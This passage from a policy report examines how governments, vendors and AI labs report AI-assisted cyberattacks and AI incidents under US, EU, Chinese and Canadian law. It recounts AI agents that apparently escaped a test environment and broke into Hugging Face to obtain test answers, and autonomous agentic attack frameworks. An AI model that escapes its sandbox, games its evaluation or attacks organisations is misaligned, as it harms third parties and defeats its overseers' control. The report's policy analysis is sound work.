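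CISA estimates that a response takes 30 minutes, including the time to gather information. Its January 2025 proposal estimated three hours for an initial report and seven and a half for an update, although the proposal's totals (52,000 hours for 26,000 initial reports) imply two hours per initial report. The 30-minute and 2025 estimates may not cover the same questions, because the 2025 proposal listed every question CISA might ask anyone, and the software would have shown each respondent only the relevant ones.

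A hospital in the middle of a ransomware attack could file a report with CISA without creating an account. If it signed in, it could save a draft, track the report and follow up with the agency. It would send any malicious files through a separate form, with the incident number to link them to the report. Mascellino adds that a federal programme can protect the information from disclosure, which matters to a hospital that fears lawsuits.

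Neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions a question about AI, though neither lists every question on the form. The ATT&CK terms are unlikely to fill the gap, since Anthropic's analysts found that the catalogue had no number for an agent that runs a whole attack by itself. The 2025 proposal included a written description of the incident, where a victim could mention AI, but analysts would have to search the text for it. If a report didn't mention AI, they couldn't tell whether the victim had ruled it out or never considered it.

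Adding a question about AI would not be hard. In late 2024, one commenter suggested collecting information on how well prepared victims were, and in January 2025 CISA proposed a new question with four possible answers. The AI question would need a "don't know" option, which most victims would probably choose, and a space for evidence.

The ATT&CK terms may also be less useful for connecting attacks than CISA hopes. Many unrelated groups now use the same few frameworks, so two hospitals could report the same techniques even if different groups attacked them.

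### What advisories contain

CISA's alert on agentic frameworks, dated 30 November, is an example of a general advisory. It opens with the "numerous incidents" CISA has seen at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations. Most of the rest is advice on reducing exposure to the internet, detecting automated intrusions and rehearsing a response. It ends with links to other warnings and a disclaimer that CISA endorses none of the companies mentioned.

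The alert names five frameworks, but no victims, attackers or AI models, and has no list of indicators. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies attackers had breached. Critics complained about similar omissions in Anthropic's report on GTG-1002. CISA's omissions are easier to justify, because the alert was meant to get organisations to fix known weaknesses, and its advice to install patches and use stronger logins applies whoever the attacker is. But a hospital that wants to know whether Artex has been in its network has to follow the alert's links.

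One link leads to an FBI alert of 13 November, which has much more about the tool. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the alert covers the industries attackers have targeted, the kinds of systems the agents tend to exploit and the AI models they use most. The information on models came from an analysis of Artex installations that attackers controlled, not from victims' logs.

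### How national bodies differ

The most useful way to sort these publications is by whether the agency is describing a case it knows about, assessing the threat in general, or passing on someone else's discovery. Headlines tend to call all three "warnings" from governments.

Ukraine's national CERT, CERT-UA, published the most specific warning in July 2025. Its advisory described LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to generate commands. The Hacker News reported that CERT-UA began with reports of suspicious emails, identified the malicious files and the model, and attributed the activity with medium confidence to the Russian state group APT28. Using the advisory, readers could look for the files and other researchers could examine the malware, as the security firm Cato Networks soon did.

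Italy's national cybersecurity agency also described particular attacks. Otto reports that the agency identified the attackers' software and found six AI agents at work, one coordinating the others. They compromised large numbers of systems within hours. Switzerland's BACS gave less detail. It said that companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors had reported the country's first such attacks. A Swiss hospital would learn from this that the attacks had happened and that it should act quickly, but not what to look for.

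The NCSC published several kinds of document within a few weeks. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, from 24 November, is based at least partly on incidents that organisations in several sectors had reported, and the agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. By contrast, *Cyber chief* is a forecast that AI-powered attacks will hit critical infrastructure within two years, and *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* is about how better models affect every organisation's risk.

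The "marked rise" is plausible. It began soon after Artex came out, and incident response firms told Reuters they saw between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than last year. But Martin quotes no count or baseline from the NCSC, and the firms' figures cover all breaches, not just AI-assisted ones. Some of the increase may be because investigators now have a name for what they are seeing.

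Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has mostly given general assessments. In August 2026, the BSI and the domestic intelligence service said they expected more capable models to make the threat worse, as *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026) reported. In November, the BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, said that Germany might have to prepare for "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks became cheap. The BSI's annual report has figures, including an index of the country's overall cyber risk that rose by half in a year, according to *KI und Cybersecurity* (2026), a blog post by the email provider mailbox. Because the index covers the whole threat, it doesn't show how many attacks used AI.

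CERTs also repeat what vendors find. ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025) told Thai readers about AI-powered ransomware that the Slovak security firm ESET had discovered three days earlier. ThaiCERT cites a CyberScoop article, so the information had passed from a vendor to a journalist to a CERT. It reached people who might otherwise have missed it, but anyone who counted both ESET's and ThaiCERT's publications would count one discovery twice.

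| Body | Publication | Type | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-UA, Ukraine | Advisory, July 2025 | Specific case | Malicious files, the model and a suspected group |
| Italy's cybersecurity agency | Alert, November 2026 | Specific campaign | The attackers' software, number of agents and pace |
| BACS, Switzerland | Announcement, November 2026 | Specific cases, few details | First confirmed attacks, in at least two sectors |
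| NCSC, UK | Blog post, November 2026 | Observed trend and advice | A "marked rise" since September |
| CISA, US | Alert, November 2026 | Observed trend and advice | "Numerous" incidents and five named frameworks |
| BSI, Germany | Press release, November 2026 | General warning | A forecast of many more attacks |
| ThaiCERT, Thailand | News item, August 2025 | Repeat of a vendor's finding | A wider audience for ESET's discovery |

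### How vendors find cases

ESET found PromptLock on VirusTotal, a service where people upload suspicious files and researchers can search them. Collections like this are the easiest place to look for new malware, and a researcher who finds a sample can often see how it uses an AI model. But the sample alone can't show that anyone has used it in an attack. ESET thought PromptLock was only a proof of concept.

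Vendors learn about real attacks mainly from telemetry, the data their products send back from customers' computers and networks. If a hospital and a bank use the same vendor, its analysts may notice that both received traffic from the same server, which neither customer could discover alone. However, telemetry covers only paying customers, and a small hospital may not be one.

Paid investigations produce more detailed evidence. A vendor hired by a hospital can copy disks, reconstruct the attacker's movements and read the ransom negotiations, which is where Unit 42 found an attacker boasting about using AI. The client can usually influence what the vendor publishes, so many of these cases stay private or are published without the client's name.

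Researchers can also study attackers directly. Censys, a firm that scans the internet, found more than 1,600 Artex control panels open to anyone, and the FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher. Some may belong to legitimate security testers, so the count measures how far the tool has spread rather than how many attacks it has caused. Flashpoint, another security firm, watches criminal forums. Its vice president of intelligence, Ian Gray, told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors to teach them to run the frameworks. This suggests that free tools haven't yet made AI-assisted hacking easy for everyone.

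Vendors, like labs, have a commercial interest in what they report. A vendor that sells protection against fast attacks benefits when customers hear that attacks are getting faster. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), for example, warns that the frameworks reduce the skill attackers need and speed up intrusions, and Cisco filed it under the names of four of its security products. The warning may still be true, and the FBI came to similar conclusions the same day.

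### The Artex thefts and the labs' response

On 13 November 2026, Amazon, whose cloud business has its own threat intelligence team, reported that several groups linked to China had used Artex to steal API keys for AI models. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more keys. According to Greig, Amazon described this as a large, self-sustaining operation. Another Artex campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges and used deepfakes to get past identity checks.

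The labs whose models the thieves used should have had some of the best evidence, because the thieves' prompts would have been recorded under the key owners' names. A lab could have said whether it had noticed the thefts before Amazon did, how many keys it had cancelled and whether it had told their owners. Greig's article includes no statement from any lab.

The article does include a response from the developer of Artex, whom it identifies as a Chinese security engineer, Li Puhua. In a statement on 8 October, the developer said that malicious actors had abused the tool and denied responsibility for their crimes. The developer later removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub, but this had little effect because copies and a commercial version continued to circulate. The company ThreatBook had the same problem when it withdrew the open-source version of its testing tool, CyberStrikeAI, after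 attackers abused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reported that independent copies are still available.

The labs that publish the most about misuse may not have seen much of what people do with Artex. The tool works with Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, but the FBI said that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations and that DeepSeek's dominated. It attributed their popularity to low cost, good performance and a lack of visible safeguards when attackers presented the work as security testing. Attackers can also run some of these models privately, where no lab can monitor them. For attacks like these, defenders depend almost entirely on reports from vendors and victims.

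### How far governments depend on private reports

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *AI and Cybersecurity* in November 2026. The summary gives two example attacks. In one, from June 2026, someone used several AI agents to test malware against different security products until it could evade them. In the other, from February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into poorly protected devices with stolen passwords. GAO credits both examples to its "analysis of industry reporting".

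The leading examples of AI-assisted attacks in GAO's report to Congress came from companies, even though GAO had interviewed agency officials and held a multi-day meeting of experts from government, industry and academia. It may have chosen these examples because agencies keep their own cases confidential.

Several of GAO's experts named insufficient data sharing and fragmented regulation as key challenges for defenders who use AI tools. That subject is wider than reports of misuse, but GAO's 16 policy options also include better sharing of information about cyber threats. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise calls for more effective sharing, and finds no widely accepted framework for tracking how AI's hacking abilities develop.

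The November alerts show the same dependence. The FBI used Censys's count of Artex control panels, and CISA referred readers to Google's and Microsoft's blogs. This is sensible, since the companies had useful information and CISA would have wasted time duplicating it. But an official reference can make a company's claim look as though a government has checked it. In its disclaimer, CISA says only that it endorses no company or product, and readers can't tell which of the linked findings, if any, its own incident data supports.

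Governments have even less ability to check what AI labs tell them. A survey of 111 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology found that the US government cannot verify the leading labs' claims, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The respondents also worried that relying on the industry's expertise could let the industry shape its own regulation.

CISA, the NCSC and BACS know from their own work or from victims' reports that AI-assisted attacks are happening. They rely on companies mostly for details, such as which model an attacker used, how widely a tool has spread and which group is behind it. A CERT could get some of these details itself if victims preserved better logs and labs answered its questions about particular accounts.

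## Deciding whether the law requires a report

As of December 2026, an American AI lab that catches a customer hacking into a hospital usually has no legal duty to tell a government about it. The hospital may have to report the attack, and companies that provide AI in Europe or China have further duties. A lab or a victim can work out which duties apply by answering four questions in order.

1. Does the organisation provide AI, or is it the victim of an attack? Laws on AI incidents bind companies that develop or provide AI, while laws on cyber incidents mostly bind organisations whose own systems come under attack.
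2. Is the law in force, and does it cover this company and this model?
3. Does the event meet the law's definition? Most misuse drops out at this point.
4. Who must receive the report, how soon, and what must it contain?

| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Recipient and deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Yes |
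| New York, RAISE Act | Developers above the same threshold | The same four kinds | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers above the same threshold | The same four kinds | Emergency management agency and attorney general, 72 hours | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Model providers | Serious incident | European AI Office, without undue delay | Yes |
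| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | Serious incident | National authority, 2 to 15 days | Due in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay |
| China, generative AI measures | Providers of public services | Illegal content or illegal use | Competent authorities, no fixed number of hours | Yes |
| China, network incident measures | Network operators | Incident above a set severity | Usually 1 to 4 hours, depending on the operator | Yes |
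| US, CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | CISA, 72 or 24 hours | No, the final rule was still under review on 10 November |

### The American state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the three state laws as versions of one template. California's came first and has applied since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A very capable model can fall below this threshold if its developer trained it efficiently. The law encourages reports about such models but doesn't require them.

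All three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). There are four kinds:

- "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model), if this results in death or bodily injury
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
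- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did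 it.

These definitions exclude almost all misuse. Suppose the hospital's attacker locks its files and a patient dies as a result. The lab would probably have nothing to report to California. One death is far below 50, nobody stole the model, and the agent was doing what the criminal wanted, so it is hard to call this a loss of control. The lab might have to report the death if the agent had caused it by deleting the backups on its own initiative. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so the lab's lawyers would have to decide whether the term covers an agent that disobeys a criminal user.

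If an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so it isn't a general duty to warn people in danger.

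The report can be brief. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law doesn't require indicators of compromise, prompts or the names of victims. Reports are exempt from public records requests, but the state may pass them to the federal government. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they don't face this penalty.

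Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to the office, so the hospital or its security vendor could file a report even if the lab did not. The office must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public.

New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed 15 days and a duty to report only when an incident had definitely occurred. Legislators got the deadline cut to 72 hours and the duty extended to cases where a company reasonably believes there has been an incident. The final version, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, kept the 72-hour deadline, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York's reporting form will cover the same four items as California's, according to IRMI,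 a publisher on insurance and risk. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists penalties in the earlier version of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the governor's signature, sets the same deadline and penalties. The 72 hours begin when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for a lab to delay its report by continuing to investigate. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says that many of the act's duties begin only in 2028, but the engrossed bill sets no such later date for incident reports.

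### The EU AI Act

The EU's definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold for harm, and one death is enough to meet it. The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If the hospital's patient died in France, the lab might have to report the case in Europe but not in California.

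The definition covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and it includes indirect harm. It would therefore be risky for a lab to rely on the argument that its agent did what the criminal asked and so did not malfunction.

The duty on AI labs comes from Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must track and document serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever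 is higher.

Article 55 says only that reports must come "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns this into fixed deadlines for companies that sign it:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

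Signatories also promise to update the AI Office while an incident is unresolved and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. They describe the chain of events, the model's part in it and their response, which is far more than the American states require. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. A company that didn't sign still has the duty in Article 55 but has to show in some other way that it complies.

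Article 73 sets a separate duty for high-risk systems, which are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring or sorting emergency patients. A general coding agent isn't normally one of these, so the attack on the hospital would not trigger this duty. But if a criminal tampered with an AI system the hospital uses to decide which patients to treat first, and a patient died as a result, the system's provider would have up to ten days to tell the national market surveillance authority. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and fifteen days for most other serious incidents.

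The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider therefore has to check which date applies to its system before working out a reporting deadline.

### China's broader duties

China has a rule that applies directly to ordinary misuse. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) lists the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in 2023, among the foundations of the country's AI regulation. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers a customer using its service for illegal activities must act against the customer, keep records and report to the competent authorities.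 It must also report illegal content. The Interim Measures set no minimum amount of damage for a report and no fixed number of hours for making it.

If a customer used a Chinese lab's chatbot to attack a hospital in Shanghai, the lab would have to report the customer even if the attack failed. But the Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably would not help a hospital in Ohio. They also do not help when attackers run a downloaded Chinese model on their own computers.

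The rule is also dangerously broad. Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal, so the rule can require a lab to report dissidents as well as hackers. The same wording would be less dangerous in a country with stronger protection for speech, but labs would still have to judge which of their customers were breaking the law.

Victims in China have much less time than those elsewhere. Since November 2025, national measures on cybersecurity incidents have required operators of critical information infrastructure to report relatively serious incidents within one hour. Most other network operators have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace authority. A hospital is unlikely to know within four hours that it is under attack, let alone whether the attacker is using AI, so first reports will often be short and partly wrong.

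### CIRCIA and the duties of victims

The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its reporting duties cannot start until CISA issues a final rule. Poireault (2026) reports in *US* that the agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026. On 6 October, the law firm Wiley reported in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the draft final rule had since gone to the White House budget office. The government has not published the text. Wiley noted that the office often clears final rules within a few weeks, but Mascellino reported that this one was still waiting on 10 November.

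CIRCIA would require victims to report. A covered organisation would have to tell CISA within 72 hours of when it reasonably believed that a reportable incident had occurred, and report any ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Poireault quotes an estimate that about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors would have to comply. The 2024 draft covers most larger companies in these sectors. It can also cover some kinds of organisation, including hospitals, even if they count as small businesses.

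Under the draft, a hospital would also have to keep its logs, technical evidence and communications about the incident for two years. This could matter as much as the deadline, because if a lab later discovered that one of its customers had attacked the hospital, investigators could compare the hospital's logs with the lab's records. CISA could subpoena an organisation that didn't report, and the government could take it to court. To encourage victims to be open, CIRCIA would exempt reports from freedom of information requests and generally prevent regulators from using them as evidence against the victim.

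Until the final rule takes effect, the hospital's duty to report depends on several other laws. Federal health privacy law, for example, gives the hospital up to 60 days to notify the Department of Health and Human Services of a breach affecting 500 or more patients. That notice is about the stolen records, and the department may learn nothing about the attacker.

CIRCIA would not require the lab whose model the attacker used to report the attack. A lab might have to report if it operated critical infrastructure and criminals broke into its own systems, but a banned customer's attack on somebody else is not an incident in the lab's systems. The government could therefore receive the hospital's report within three days without ever getting the prompts that explain the attack.

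### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was a control incident rather than misuse, and it has become the main test of the state laws. Arnold and Llerena set out the facts. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an entire attack on it. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with its usual safety classifiers switched off. The agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

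At the time, only California's law was in force. Illinois's governor had signed that state's act ten days before Hugging Face's announcement, and New York's would not take effect for more than five months. The three laws' definitions are identical, so the analysis would be the same in each state.

Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the breach. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so the only category that could still require a report is the one for deceptive models, which they divide into three elements.

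For the law to require a report, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Getting around its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers looks deceptive. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and public accounts don't show whether they tried to hide what they were doing.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but to measure the agents' hacking skills on a set task in a controlled environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena know, OpenAI had not planned for an attack on a real company. They think this element is arguably met.

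Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy, because the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. Greater hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more serious, but so do most improvements in AI models.

The case for this element is stronger than they suggest. The agents seem to have shown two of the three behaviours in the definition of catastrophic risk, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evading a developer's control. A regulator could argue that a model that does these things uninstructed has made a later catastrophe materially more likely, even though this breach did little damage. OpenAI would reply that the regulator still had to connect the breach to 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses. No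 court has settled the question, and a lab that wanted to avoid reporting would have a respectable argument.

California would have learned little even from a mandatory report, because OpenAI could have met the requirements with a date, a legal explanation and a few sentences. Arnold and Llerena write that officials would want to know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before and how quickly it warned Hugging Face. OpenAI voluntarily published a summary, but many of these details were still missing when Arnold and Llerena wrote.

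California might also have learned something about the breach from the summaries that SB 53 requires. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Testing an unreleased model is internal use, so the breach should affect OpenAI's next assessment. But the law doesn't require the summary to describe particular incidents, and the public cannot see it.

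In Europe, the Code's deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit what happened better. It is less clear how the duty applies to an unreleased model.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The campaign by GTG-1002, a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, is an easier case. California's SB 53 was not yet law when Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025, but even if the same campaign happened today with a model above the computing threshold, Anthropic would almost certainly have no duty to report it to the state.

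The attackers used Claude through accounts and did not steal its weights. Claude worked under their direction, and Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries, so the category for loss of control doesn't apply. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer, but the deception here was between Claude and the attackers.

Only the category for catastrophic harm needs more thought. SB 53 includes intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that stolen trade secrets count toward the $1 billion threshold. But Anthropic didn't estimate the losses, and it isn't obvious that copying a company's files counts as damaging or losing them. The attackers also chose the targets and approved the important steps, which makes it difficult to show that there was "no meaningful human oversight".

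The oversight condition can exclude a serious attack because a person supervised the AI. Suppose a military officer used an AI agent to shut down hospitals across a country, and more than 50 patients died. If the officer approved each stage, the attack could fall outside the definition, but if the agent ran unattended, the deaths would count. This distinction makes some sense in a law about autonomous AI, but very little in one meant to inform the government of dangerous misuse.

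The EU's rules might have covered GTG-1002, because stealing personal data can breach fundamental rights and the Code sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But Anthropic has not said whether any victims were European.

CIRCIA would give the US government another way to hear about such a campaign. The targets included banks and chemical manufacturers, and those in the United States could have to report a successful intrusion within 72 hours of reasonably believing it had happened. But a victim of careful espionage may have no reason to believe there was an intrusion until the lab warns it. If the lab has no duty to warn victims, the 72 hours may start months late or never.

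### Voluntary reporting

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA goes beyond the state laws, but it is voluntary. Its last three practices for labs are coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. For the Hugging Face breach, following them would mean OpenAI warning Hugging Face, informing the authorities and publishing an account, whether or not the breach met California's definition.

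Other practices would make these reports easier to produce. The agencies recommend that labs set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses in advance, then rehearse how to report them. Labs should also have a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. A company in Hugging Face's position would then know whom to contact if it suspected that a lab's agent was in its systems.

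Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, describes the guidance as a response to a summer in which several companies' models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. The guidance focuses on these control incidents, so it doesn't cover misuse by GTG-1002 or the hospital's attacker. A lab could apply the same three practices to misuse, but the agencies have not asked labs to do so.

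The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too, so it cannot create a legal duty to report an incident.

### Are the triggers too narrow?

The best argument for narrow triggers is that the people who receive reports have limited time. A proposal in *All Governances Papers*, a collection from Apollo Research, which tests AI models, compares AI incidents with a company's handling of cyberattacks. If the company's definition of an attack is too narrow, it misses some attacks; if it is too wide, the security team wastes time; and if it is too complicated, attackers gain time while staff work out whether it applies.

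Anthropic alone banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in one year. Johnson reports that lab researchers think models may have escaped from test environments hundreds or even thousands of times over the summer of 2026. If a state emergency office received a separate report about each ban and each escape, it could easily overlook the few that required action. Many of the reports would also contain information about customers who turned out to be innocent.

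Narrow triggers also protect smaller companies. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. Amendments narrowed the definitions and exempted, for example, risks from information publicly available elsewhere, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Without this exemption, a lab might have to investigate whenever a criminal asked its model for something anyone could look up in a library.

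Arnold and Llerena object that such a high threshold is unnecessary, because a report is only a few sentences long and takes a lab almost no effort, while the government would hear about a disaster that killed 50 people even if no lab reported it. They also argue that often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive or a risk has grown until someone has investigated, yet the law requires a report only after those questions are answered. They would prefer triggers based on how much officials could learn from an incident.

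The laws' stated purpose strengthens this criticism. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should tie reporting duties to specific policy goals. In SB 53, the California Legislature says reports should keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". But three of the four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, and the fourth depends on a difficult legal judgement. Such triggers are much better suited to investigating a disaster than to giving early warning.

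The volume of reports is a good reason not to require a detailed one on every banned account within 72 hours. It is a weaker reason to exclude GTG-1002 or the Hugging Face breach, since the labs had already judged both important enough to investigate and write about publicly. A short confidential notice of each would not have overwhelmed California.

From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether the year was safe or the law's definition of an incident excluded what went wrong.

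## Reporting individual users to the police and to child-protection bodies

Some reports concern a single user rather than a campaign or an escaped agent. A lab may suspect that a user is about to kill someone, or find that a user is making sexual images of children. Canada has no national rule on when a lab must tell the police about a user it suspects is about to kill someone. American law requires companies to report any child sexual abuse material (CSAM) they become aware of.

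### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then committed suicide. Six of the victims were under 14, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system detected the account, and staff then considered whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. Israel National News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. Some employees wanted to contact the Canadian authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. The law firm Edelson, a critic of OpenAI, writes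 in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that roughly a dozen employees reviewed the activity.

OpenAI told reporters that it refers a user to the police if there is "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", a threshold 1News (2026) also reported. O'Leary wrote that staff had not found "credible and imminent planning". Under this rule, a user whose conversations worried everyone who read them could still fall below the threshold if nothing in them indicated a date or a place.

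The federal police, the RCMP, confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI discovered a second account once the attacker's name was public. The ban had therefore stopped OpenAI from seeing activity on one account without keeping the attacker off ChatGPT.

The police had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms, but OpenAI did not have this information. A referral in June 2025 would have let the police consider the conversations alongside that history and given them a reason to look at the case again. It might not have prevented the shooting, since they had already intervened at least once.

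### What OpenAI changed

In the letter, dated 26 February, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria. OpenAI can now refer a user even if they haven't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

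Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and got no answer. The date matters because "several months ago" suggests the work began before the shooting. If the new criteria were in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to old bans and might have found this one.

OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of its automated systems. Solomon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 4 March. In Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*, Solomon says Altman confirmed that OpenAI was reviewing previously flagged cases under the new standard. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

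### What Canada has proposed

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, but Parliament has not yet passed it. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. Even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, it may take years to come fully into force, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026).

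Under section 51, if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper thinks this requirement is almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

But the text on the Parliament of Canada website does not require chatbot companies to tell the police about a user. They would have to give a new Digital Safety Commission their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. A company without any criteria could apparently comply by saying so. Companies would also have to state how many notifications they made, to which agencies and in what circumstances, though the public version would leave out the circumstances.

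Section 52 lets the government add regulations on how chatbots handle such users, and the law firm network GALA notes that the commission could issue guidance on when to contact the police.

If the bill had been law in June 2025, ChatGPT might have referred the attacker to a crisis line, provided describing gun violence counts as expressing an intention. The public could have read OpenAI's threshold, but the police would still not have been alerted.

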